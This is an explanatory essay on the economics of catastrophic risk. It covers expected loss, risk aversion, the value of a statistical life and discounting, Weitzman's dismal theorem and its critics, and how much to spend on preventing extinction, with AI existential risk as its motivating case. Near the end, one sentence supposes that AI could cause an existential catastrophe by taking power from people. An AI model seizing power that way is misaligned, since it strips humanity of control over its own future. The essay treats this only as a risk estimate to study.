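# The economics of catastrophic risk and its neglect in commentary on AI

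## The basic concepts: expected loss, risk aversion, discounting and the value of a life

The economics of catastrophic risk studies how much a society should give up to avoid events that are unlikely but would do enormous damage. Economists developed most of its tools to study hazards such as natural disasters, epidemics, nuclear weapons and especially climate change. More recently, a few economists have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). The tools use only a handful of ideas from ordinary economics.

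### Expected loss

An expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of losing $5 billion has an expected loss of $4.5 billion. A 1% chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion, more than twice as much, even though there is a 99% chance of losing nothing. Someone who plans only for the most likely outcome will prepare for the first danger and ignore the second. Economists call the second kind tail risk, which is the risk of outcomes that are far from the expected one, unlikely and very costly.

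*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of extreme events in environmental economics, reports that 3 of the last 71 US hurricanes up to 2017 each did more than $31.1 billion of damage. Harvey did $125 billion in August 2017. If those counts are a fair guide to the odds, hurricanes above that $31.1 billion threshold add at least $1.3 billion to the expected damage of every hurricane, even though only about 4 in 100 are that destructive.

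Expected loss in money is a flawed guide to catastrophes because it counts a dollar the same whether the person losing it is rich or destitute, and it leaves out deaths.

### Utility and risk aversion

Economists deal with the first weakness by measuring losses in utility, a number for how well off a person is. Utility rises with consumption, meaning what a person uses up in goods and services over a year, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The standard formula has the name "constant relative risk aversion". In the version that the Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies to AI, it reads:

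u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption and log is the natural logarithm. The parameter γ (gamma), the degree of risk aversion, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ = 1 and a quarter as much if γ = 2. The constant ū (u-bar) sets how good it is to be alive at all.

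The utility a person gains from repeated doublings of income depends heavily on γ. The table shows the gain for increases from today's consumption, which is set to 1.

| Consumption | Gain at γ = 1 | Gain at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.875 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| Without limit | Without limit | 1 |

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility. At γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, and an endless series of doublings would add 1 in total. This limit exists because the exponent 1−γ is negative when γ is above 1, so c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. Dividing it by 1−γ, which is also negative, gives a negative number that rises towards zero. Utility therefore rises towards ū and never exceeds it.

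The same curvature makes people dislike gambles, hence the name. A coin toss that doubles a person's consumption on heads and halves it on tails raises consumption by 25% on average. A person with γ = 1 is indifferent to this toss, while a person with γ = 2 refuses it and would accept only if tails reduced consumption by no more than a third.

The effect is larger for catastrophes. Suppose someone faces a 1% chance of losing 90% of their consumption. Their expected loss is 0.9% of consumption. Their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to eliminate the risk, is about 2.3% of consumption at γ = 1 and about 8.3% at γ = 2.

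Estimates of γ depend on the evidence used. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) collect British estimates of about 1.3 from surveys of life satisfaction, 1.5 from the progressivity of income tax, 1.6 from the way consumption responds to interest rates and 2.2 from the demand for insurance. For judging public projects they recommend 1.25, up from the government's current 1, because they trust evidence from collective choices more than evidence from private ones. They also warn that γ is used to represent dislike of risk, dislike of inequality between people and dislike of ups and downs over time. These are different attitudes, and no theory requires them to be equally strong.

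All this evidence seems to come from ordinary incomes and losses. Nobody has observed how people value a hundredfold rise in consumption, so applying γ to such cases is extrapolation.

### The value of a statistical life

To address the second weakness, that money losses leave out death, economists use evidence from the small risks that people take or avoid every day. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Removing the risk would prevent one death on average, and the group would pay 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut, which in this example is also $10 million.

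Economists also estimate the value of a life from wages. The economist Kip Viscusi told Marketplace (2019) that American workers earn about $1,000 a year more, on average, for accepting a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, which again comes to $10 million per expected death. The approach goes back to Thomas Schelling's work in 1968. Viscusi and Aldy explain that it values the reduced probability of death for everyone affected, rather than the lives that turn out to have been saved.

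US government agencies use somewhat different values for a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, as prices and real incomes have risen. The Environmental Protection Agency's public guidance, *Mortality Risk Valuation*, recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their study.

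The value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects how people trade money against small risks of death, not the price of a particular person. A worker who takes $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death has an implied VSL of $10 million, but would not take $10 million for certain death, and few people could raise that much to escape it. The EPA notes that its regulations typically cut risks by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. The method is well supported for changes in that range, but applying it to much larger ones needs further argument.

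The VSL also determines the constant ū. Jones starts from a 40-year-old with a VSL of $10 million and 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the formula without ū would give every living person negative utility, implying that everyone would be better off dead. At γ = 2, ū has to be 7 to match the factor of six, which makes utility today 7 − 1 = 6 and its ceiling 7.

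On those figures, a person who dies loses 6 units of utility a year, while unlimited wealth would add 1. The ratio is sensitive to γ. With the same factor of six and the British review's recommended γ of 1.25, the ceiling is 10, so unlimited wealth adds 4. At γ = 1 there is no ceiling, but consumption would have to rise about 400-fold to double the utility of a year of life.

### Discounting

Many of the costs and benefits of avoiding a catastrophe lie decades ahead, and economists usually give later ones less weight. They do this for two separate reasons, which are easy to confuse.

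One is impatience: counting future wellbeing for less simply because it comes later. The symbol ρ (rho) stands for that yearly rate, and "discount rate" without further qualification means ρ. The other reason applies only to money. If people in the future are richer, an extra pound does less for them, and γ measures how much less. With consumption growing at a rate g, the yearly discount on money is

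ρ + γ × g

a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule. UK government guidance, as Freeman and Groom set it out, currently takes 0.5% for impatience and 1 × 2% for growing wealth, then adds 1% for catastrophic risk, which makes 3.5%. On impatience alone, £100 arriving in 30 years is worth £86 today. Adding the wealth effect brings it down to £48, and the catastrophe term to £36.

The distinction matters a great deal when lives are at stake, because being richer reduces the benefit people get from an extra pound but not from staying alive. The UK therefore leaves the wealth effect out of its discount rate for health, which is 1.5%.

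The right rate of impatience, ρ, is partly an ethical question, and experts disagree about it. Some hold that people's wellbeing should count equally whenever they are born, which makes ρ zero. Others reply that a zero rate can require extreme sacrifices from people alive now for the benefit of endless future generations. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts. The mean answer for ρ was 1.1% a year, the median was 0.5% and the most common was zero. The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate for riskless projects, and over three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Small differences in ρ have large effects over long periods. Wellbeing a century from now gets 61% of the weight of wellbeing today if ρ is 0.5% a year, and about a third if it is 1.1%.

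Freeman and Groom trace the extra 1% for catastrophe in the UK's discount rate to guidance from 2003 that cited four papers. Three of them used an individual's yearly chance of dying, and the fourth used the perceived risk that humanity would end within 100 years. Freeman and Groom also point out that the risk of a disaster that leaves survivors much poorer should lower the rate, because saving for them becomes more valuable, while the risk of one that leaves no survivors should raise it, because saving is less likely to benefit anyone.

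One proposal is to use a discount rate of 3% a year for ordinary projects lasting up to 30 years, and 1.5% for projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness. A benefit of £100 in 30 years is worth £41 today at 3% and £64 at 1.5%, so the choice of rate can decide whether a protective project goes ahead.

### How yearly risks add up

A hazard rate, written δ (delta), is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If δ stays constant, the chance of getting through T years safely is e^(−δT). For small rates, this is nearly the same as the yearly chance of safety raised to the power T. A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over 10 years and a 33% chance over 40 years. Adding up the yearly rates would give 40% over 40 years, which is too high because each year's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened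 before then.

The conversion also works in reverse. A 10% chance of catastrophe over the next 40 years implies an average hazard of about 0.26% a year. Jones uses rates of 1% and 2% for AI and calls them "completely made up", chosen to show how the trade-offs work.

A constant hazard of extinction has the same arithmetic effect as impatience. If the rate of pure time preference, ρ, is 0.5% a year and the extinction hazard, δ, is 1%, the weight on future wellbeing falls by about 1.5% a year, partly from preference and partly because nobody may be alive to enjoy it. But people can change δ, whereas they can't change ρ. Lowering δ permanently makes humanity more likely to survive to each later year, so the benefit of safety work depends on how much weight those years get. The hazard also may not be constant. A new technology might bring a single dangerous moment, after which the hazard falls.

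### Why the question arises for AI

AI brings these ideas together because many of the same people expect both the gains and the danger. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, recalls that Sam Altman told a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and that great companies would arise in the meantime. Altman had just funded a new AI safety research venture that became OpenAI. Leading researchers at OpenAI and Google have since warned of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and some developers and scientists put its probability well above negligible. Jones thinks the gains and the danger probably go together, because an AI able to speed up growth enormously is also the kind most likely to be able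 to destroy its makers.

Economists built these tools for problems that combine a small probability of an enormous loss with a large gain. One question is what the tools imply for AI, namely how much risk the gains could justify and how much it is worth spending to reduce that risk. The other is how often economists who write for the public apply the tools to AI, and why they so often seem not to.

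## Fat tails and the dismal theorem in climate economics

Climate economists have already argued over whether their models left out the worst possible outcomes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) started the argument by showing that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no finite limit, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. The dispute is probably the closest precedent for a debate about AI, though its vocabulary, especially the phrase "fat tails", fits only some AI risks.

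### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part far from the middle, where the extreme outcomes lie. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution, or bell curve, probabilities shrink exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme. In a fat tail, they shrink more slowly than exponentially. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a level x is proportional to 1/x^a for some fixed exponent a. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail.

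Weitzman's main example was climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C, and could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a Pareto and a normal curve to the upper half of that range, giving both a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of 4.5°C or more.

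| Climate sensitivity of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

On the Pareto curve, the probability falls by a factor of about eight each time the temperature doubles. On the normal curve, it falls by a factor of about 25 from 3°C to 6°C, and by a factor of tens of millions from 6°C to 12°C. The curves are hard to tell apart where most of the evidence lies, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

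That difference matters because 10°C of warming would threaten civilisation. Weitzman cited a heat-stress study that found that at 11°C to 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, six hours of exposure would kill. He did not claim to know which curve was right, and called putting probabilities on values above 4.5°C little more than conjecture.

### How the dismal theorem works

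The theorem explains why a tail might be fat and what follows if it is. The model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after climate damage, is C. Y, the natural logarithm of C, measures growth. If Y is zero, future consumption equals today's, and each fall of 2.3 in Y divides future consumption by ten.

With the utility function from the previous section, the value of an extra unit of consumption, called marginal utility, is C^(−γ), which equals e^(−γY). The theorem concerns its average over all possible futures:

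E[M] = β × E[e^(−γY)]

E stands for expected value, and β, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for impatience. E[M] is how much consumption people should be willing to give up today to get one small extra unit for certain in the future.

Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution and that its mean μ and its standard deviation s, which measures its spread, are both known. Then

E[M] = β × e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

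This is finite for every s but grows extremely fast. At γ = 2, the spread multiplies E[M] by 1.65 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 66 million when s is 3.

In reality nobody knows s. In the climate case it stands, very loosely, for how strongly the climate and the economy react to greenhouse gases, and researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n. They start with a prior distribution, which expresses their beliefs before they see the data, and update it by Bayes' rule. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to 1/s^k because this form favours no particular scale. After n observations, the probability of a very large s is roughly proportional to 1/s^(n+k), so more data make such a value less likely but never rule it out.

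Because the spread is unknown, researchers have to forecast Y by averaging over many normal curves, most of them narrow and a few very wide. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks almost like a normal curve in the middle. Instead of a normal curve's thin tails, though, it has fat ones that shrink like those of a Pareto distribution.

E[M] now diverges because, as s grows, the probability of s shrinks only like a power of s, while the multiplier grows like e^(γ²s²/2). For example, let γ = 2 and n + k = 100, which represents a great deal of evidence, and ignore constants. At s = 5, the probability term is about 10^−70 and the multiplier about 10^22, so their product is negligible. At s = 20, the probability term is about 10^−130 and the multiplier about 10^347. More data only raise the value of s at which the multiplier outweighs the small probability. The conclusion holds for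 any γ above zero, and for any utility function whose risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

### Removing the infinity with a cap

Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything for a slightly safer future. Weitzman did not recommend this, and he removed the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption, D. People die below that level, so no outcome can be worse than reaching it.

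He tied the floor to a parameter λ (lambda), which resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole. It is the rate at which society would trade consumption against the probability of its own destruction, in multiples of current consumption. For γ above 1,

D = [1 + (γ−1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1))

At γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1+λ) of today's consumption. In the estimates Weitzman used, the value of a statistical life is roughly 100 times one person's yearly consumption. If λ is 100 on that basis, the floor is about 1%. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%.

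E[M] is now finite, but its size depends on λ. Marginal utility at the floor is about 10,000 if λ is 100 and about a million if λ is 1,000. For any fixed λ, enough data would make the floor so improbable that it added almost nothing to E[M]. But a large enough λ would make that contribution significant again, however much data we had, and nobody has a good estimate of λ for a civilisation.

Weitzman later illustrated how large the numbers can be. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed curve implied about a 5% chance of at least 10°C of warming. At $10 million, a statistical life was worth about 200 years of average American income, so if such warming amounted to the death of humanity, each person should be willing to pay ten years' income to avoid the 5% risk. He acknowledged that this figure would be lower because the disaster was centuries away, but that counting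 the death of everyone and not just one person would raise it, perhaps a great deal. In the same article he called infinity a "side show" and objected mainly that conclusions about climate policy rested on assumptions about the tail that nobody could check.

### How the standard models left the tail out

Economists mostly study climate policy with integrated assessment models, computer models that link economic growth, emissions, temperature and damage. According to Weitzman, most economists using these models treated central forecasts of damage as if they were certain, then varied a few parameters to see what changed. The few who formally modelled uncertainty used thin-tailed probability distributions, often cut off at an arbitrary point.

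The assumed damage mattered as much as the probabilities. The best-known model, William Nordhaus's DICE, used a formula in which damage rises with the square of temperature. It implies a loss of 1% of output at 2°C, 4% at 4°C and only 19% at 10°C. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, output would be about 55 times as large as today without warming and about 44 times as large with 10°C of warming, equivalent to yearly growth of 1.9% instead of 2%. With damage this mild, extreme warming hardly affects the recommended policy, however likely it is. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had meant the formula only for small rises in temperature. Economists had chosen its shape largely because it was familiar and easy to work with.

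Random simulation did not solve the problem either. A modeller who runs a simulation 1,000 times has only a 1% chance of drawing an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If that outcome accounts for much of the expected loss, nearly every set of 1,000 runs will leave out much of the loss.

Together, these choices produced advice to tighten emission limits gradually and let carbon dioxide rise to nearly 700 parts per million, about two and a half times its highest natural level in 800,000 years. Yet none of them was an argument that a catastrophe was impossible. Weitzman wanted modellers who left out the tail to have to explain why it did not matter. His critics responded, and in 2011 the *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy* published a symposium on fat tails, with articles by Weitzman, Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck.

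### Nordhaus: the theorem needs narrow conditions

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a 2010 draft by Nordhaus, classifies problems by how much the tail affects the best policy. Officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build might first plan for earthquakes that happen once a century and choose 100 metres. They could then repeat the exercise for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 and so on. If the distance barely changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it grows but levels off, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no best policy exists. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance, and the dismal theorem is an example of it.

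Strong tail dominance requires both a very fat tail and a marginal utility that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus doubted both conditions. If γ is above 1 and utility has no floor, the theory leads to the conclusion, which nobody accepts, that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^1,000,000.

He then looked for very fat tails in economic history, using 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of these periods, and the sizes of the falls followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 4.2. By his reckoning, even an exponent of 3 would trigger the theorem only if γ were at least 4, although a direct calculation from the fitted curve puts the threshold for γ at 3. The British estimates of γ in the previous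 section run from about 1.3 to 2.2, below both thresholds, so ordinary economic disasters would not trigger the theorem. The margin is narrower for falls of more than 70%, where the exponent drops to about 2.4 with a wide error range.

This evidence is useful for understanding wars, revolutions and price collapses, but much less so for the case Weitzman had in mind. The countries in the sample collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid, and none faced a hazard that struck everywhere at once.

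Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman's climate numbers. Weitzman had judged how fat the tail was by averaging the extreme percentiles of 22 studies. If the studies use different evidence, this overstates the uncertainty, because averaging gives a small, imprecise study as much weight as a large, precise one. Nordhaus also thought that ice-core records ruled out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C.

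He found no "loaded gun" of strong tail dominance in climate change, but he still thought the theorem was a powerful reminder to look for it, there and elsewhere.

### Pindyck: a thin tail can matter more

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also objects that marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, may be very large for people who have almost nothing but cannot be infinite. It might equal the value of a statistical life, or a large multiple of it if future generations are lost as well. Once marginal utility has a limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

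Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares a fat-tailed Pareto distribution with a thin-tailed exponential one. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming this century. He assumes that T degrees of warming cut consumption to 1/(1+T) of its normal level, a far larger loss than DICE assumes, and that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. The table shows the expected marginal utility from his formulas at γ = 2, relative to a value of 1 without warming.

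| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption lost by then | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | – | 13.0 | Infinite |

With the limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed exponential distribution justifies more effort to prevent warming than the fat-tailed Pareto does, because it makes moderate warming more likely. The chance of exceeding 3°C is 22% under the exponential and 16% under the Pareto.

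The same table also supports Weitzman. Raising the limit from 10°C to 20°C hardly changes the thin-tail figure but increases the fat-tail figure by about 60%. As Weitzman replied to critics of this kind, capping marginal utility removes the infinity but leaves the answer dependent on where the cap is set.

Pindyck concludes that a small but significant probability of catastrophe is enough to justify insurance, even without a fat tail, if averting the catastrophe would bring a large benefit at a reasonable cost. This practical conclusion is perhaps the most important one for other risks.

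### Millner: the utility function is the real problem

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted criticisms of the dismal theorem into three kinds: that the theorem is irrelevant to policy, that the tails are not fat, and that the utility function is wrong. He ultimately found only the third convincing.

Those who thought the theorem irrelevant to policy had noticed that it concerns only the first tiny transfer to the future. If people could put consumption aside and be certain that it would reach the future, they would put aside a finite amount and the infinity would disappear. Millner replies that cutting emissions offers no such certainty. It only makes extreme warming less likely. In his extended model, expected losses stay finite only if

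g > 1 + m(γ−1)

Here g measures how fast the probability of high temperatures falls, and m measures how steeply damage rises with temperature. A simple climate model gives g = 2. With m = 2, as in DICE, losses are then finite if γ is below 1.5. With m = 6.7, a later estimate of Weitzman's, γ has to be below 1.15. The British review recommended a γ of 1.25, and at that level of risk aversion losses are finite with m = 2 but infinite with m = 6.7.

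Millner accepts much of the case against fat tails. A different, equally defensible prior would give a thin tail. The oceans also warm so slowly that temperature at any given date has an upper limit, even if the eventual warming does not. But a finite temperature can still be too hot for people to survive, and Millner points out that the usual damage formulas leave some consumption even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption can fall to zero at some attainable temperature, and if γ is 1 or more and utility has no floor, then any positive probability of reaching zero makes expected welfare infinitely negative, whether the tail is fat or thin.

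The remaining option is to change the utility function. Millner suggests one that in effect adds a positive constant to consumption before applying the usual formula, so that zero consumption is very bad but not infinitely bad. In his example, with γ = 4 and a very fat tail, E[M] changes by a factor of about 100 million as the constant rises from 0.001 to 1, but changes little as the constant rises further.

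Choosing the constant means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be, which is partly an ethical question. Surveys may not settle it. Millner shows that a society's total loss can be infinite even if every individual considers the catastrophe only finitely bad, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. He also notes that Weitzman's formula effectively averages wellbeing over whoever is alive. The formula therefore doesn't account for a fall in population, which is a serious gap in a theory of catastrophe.

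### How a later survey judged the dispute

Conte and Kelly reviewed the literature in 2021 and did not take a side. They found no empirical work that contradicted Weitzman's fat tail for climate sensitivity, but they also knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated probabilities of extreme sensitivity fall exponentially or more slowly. Newer temperature records had, however, narrowed the uncertainty at the upper end. The theorem itself is about consumption, and almost no data exist on how economies would cope with warming of 7°C or more.

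They concluded that a finite loss can lead to the same policy as an infinite one, zero emissions, which makes much of the argument about the infinity look unnecessary. In a 2017 version of DICE, eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. One study they review sets a floor under consumption at 0.5% of today's level and finds that people should pay about 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming.

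Weitzman stressed that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so by the time people recognise a disaster it may be too late to prevent it. Conte and Kelly were more optimistic about learning. The later models they describe suggest that observing temperatures never makes a fat tail thin, but does let governments correct course, because fast warming is detected quickly and slow warming leaves more time to act. Some hazards give no warning, so this reassurance does not apply to them.

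### What carries over to AI

Both sides of the climate dispute mentioned AI without analysing it. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of other possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement".

Climate damage comes in degrees, but extinction either happens or does not. Nobody alive can lose more than everything, so the simplest model needs only a probability, p, and a fixed loss. Weitzman's own paper contains such a calculation. With his utility function at γ = 2, being alive today is worth λ and being dead is worth 0, so the risk costs p × λ in utility. Giving up a share w of consumption costs 1/(1−w) − 1. Setting the two costs equal gives the most that people would pay to remove the risk:

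w = pλ / (1 + pλ)

For a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe and λ = 1,000, this is 83% of consumption, the figure that Weitzman reports. It falls to 33% if either λ or the probability is ten times smaller. The result depends only on the product of the probability and the value of survival, not on the shape of a tail.

In the dismal theorem, uncertainty about the spread of outcomes fattens the tail and makes the expected loss grow without limit. For a single event with a fixed loss, however, the expected loss depends only on the average probability. If half of a group of equally credible experts say 0.1% and half say 10%, the calculation uses 5.05%. High estimates dominate that average, which is a reason to take them seriously, but the average can't exceed 100% however much the experts disagree.

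The expected loss can still be infinite in two ways. One is to treat extinction as zero consumption in a utility function with no lower bound, which leads to the absurd conclusion of Nordhaus's asteroid example. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of death at zero. The other is to count future generations. That could make the loss vastly larger, and if the number of future people is itself very uncertain, its distribution might have a fat tail, though this tail would be in the value of the future rather than in the damage that AI does.

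Fat tails matter for AI disasters short of extinction. A cyberattack, an engineered disease or a market crash can do a little damage or an enormous amount, so how much to prepare depends partly on the distribution of damage. Conte and Kelly report fat tails in hurricane damage, floods, landslides and the area burned by wildfires. They also discuss diseases that spread mainly through a few people with many contacts.

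Hurricanes show that damage can have a fat tail even if its physical cause does not. The most intense hurricane on record, measured by air pressure, beat the previous record by about 1%. The costliest since 1980 did 10% more damage than the next, which did 44% more than the one after it. Something similar might hold for AI, since software faults may be much alike while the harm they cause depends on how many hospitals, banks or power grids rely on the same system.

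The shape of the tail determines how misleading a short record can be. If losses follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the costliest 1% of events account for about 6% of expected losses. If they follow a fat-tailed Pareto distribution, the share is 22% with an exponent of 1.5 and 66% with an exponent of 1.1. In those Pareto cases, the worst incident so far is a poor guide to the worst still to come. None of these works fits a distribution to losses from AI, so a fat tail there is plausible by analogy but not established.

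It is therefore loose to call a high P(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, a fat tail. A 10% chance of extinction is alarming, but it is the probability of a single event, whereas a fat tail describes how slowly probabilities shrink as outcomes get more extreme. It is equally loose to argue that fat tails justify any expense or make cost-benefit analysis useless. The dismal theorem's infinite result requires marginal utility to rise without limit as consumption falls. If marginal utility has a limit, the analysis gives a finite answer, though that answer may be sensitive to the assumptions.

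A fat tail of enormous gains does not cancel a fat tail of enormous losses. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so extra probability on the most extreme riches adds almost nothing to expected utility. Dismissing the risk of extinction because nobody has shown that AI has a fat tail is as mistaken as the exaggerations. The probability of extinction could be large enough to justify expensive precautions even with a thin tail or no tail at all.

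## Putting a value on preventing extinction

How much a society should spend on preventing extinction depends on how much it values its survival. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, can treat extinction much as it treats road deaths. Analysts multiply the reduction in the risk of death by the number of people at risk, then by the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is harder to decide whose lives to count, and whether a value drawn from everyday risks still applies when everyone could die at once.

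### Three ways of counting

Suppose a programme immediately cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points for a country of 330 million people, where the VSL is $10 million.

If we count only people now alive, the programme prevents 0.001 × 330 million = 330,000 deaths on average. Preventing them is worth $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 for each of the 330 million people. This is an average over two very different outcomes, since the programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise makes no difference.

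A broader valuation still counts only people alive today, but adds what they would pay for the sake of their descendants. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, call this altruistic willingness to pay. They draw on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments. When the US Justice Department assessed rules on access to public buildings, it similarly considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay so that wheelchair users could get in.

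In Shulman and Thornley's illustration, each American pays $5 a year for projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Over ten years that comes to $16.5 billion, which would add only 0.5% to the $3.3 trillion. If people cared as much about humanity's future as about their own lives, the total would double to $6.6 trillion. In both cases, the total can't exceed what people alive today are willing to pay.

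The broadest count includes everyone who would ever live. Suppose the population stays at 330 million and people live for 80 years, so about 4.1 million are born each year. The programme then adds an average of about 4,100 lives for each future year. If each life is worth $10 million, that is $41 billion a year. At a discount rate of ρ, the present value of this benefit over all future years is $41 billion divided by ρ.

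| Discount rate (ρ) | Value of future people | Total, including the living |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1.4 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| 1.1% | $3.8 trillion | $7.1 trillion |
| 0.5% | $8.3 trillion | $11.6 trillion |
| 0.1% | $41 trillion | $45 trillion |
| 0%, for a million years | $41,000 trillion | $41,000 trillion |

The rates of 1.1%, 0.5% and zero are the mean, median and most common answers in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. Experts could therefore disagree about the value of the same programme by a factor of several thousand. Without discounting, the value is unlimited unless humanity's lifespan is finite. The value is also lower if humanity still faces a risk of extinction after the programme. If that risk were 0.1% a year, the value at a zero discount rate would be $41 trillion, as in the fourth row.

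The table also depends on an assumption about population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether it is good to bring more people into existence. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing would put zero in the middle column at every discount rate, which brings the total back to $3.3 trillion. Others would accept the whole column because they think an extra happy life is as valuable as a life saved. More data on AI or pandemics could not settle this disagreement.

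### Posner and Matheny

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, applied cost-benefit reasoning to catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Weitzman's *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (2007) quotes the book's definition of a catastrophe as an event that people think is very unlikely but that would cause harm so great and sudden that it would seem disconnected from everything before it. Posner thought the low and often unknown probability of these events was one obstacle to responding rationally. Shulman and Thornley cite the book as a precedent for their own argument and credit it with something like the observation that giving full weight to future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by the present one.

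They reject the method used in Jason Matheny's article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). By their account, it estimates cost-effectiveness on assumptions that include the far future, then compares the result with the thresholds that governments use for ordinary spending. The programme above shows the problem. Over a million years, it would add 330 billion years of life on average. US health analysts often cite a threshold of $50,000 for a year of healthy life, and at that price the programme would be worth $16,500 trillion, roughly 800 times what Americans consume in a year. Almost any project with a tiny effect on extinction would pass this test. The threshold was meant for a society that pays for its own members' care, and is a poor guide when the beneficiaries outnumber the payers by more than 10,000 to one.

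### The argument that longtermism is unnecessary

Longtermists are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future should go well. Many argue for preventing catastrophes on the ground that extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley think governments do not need this argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on prevention than they do now.

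They first estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so it need not cause extinction. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Combined, these give a risk of about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

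These probabilities are judgements, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the one for AI is the most speculative. That estimate also fits their definition imperfectly, because AI could conceivably cause an existential catastrophe by taking power from people without killing 5 billion of them. But the argument doesn't depend on AI alone. Without it, Ord's figures still give a risk of about 8% a century.

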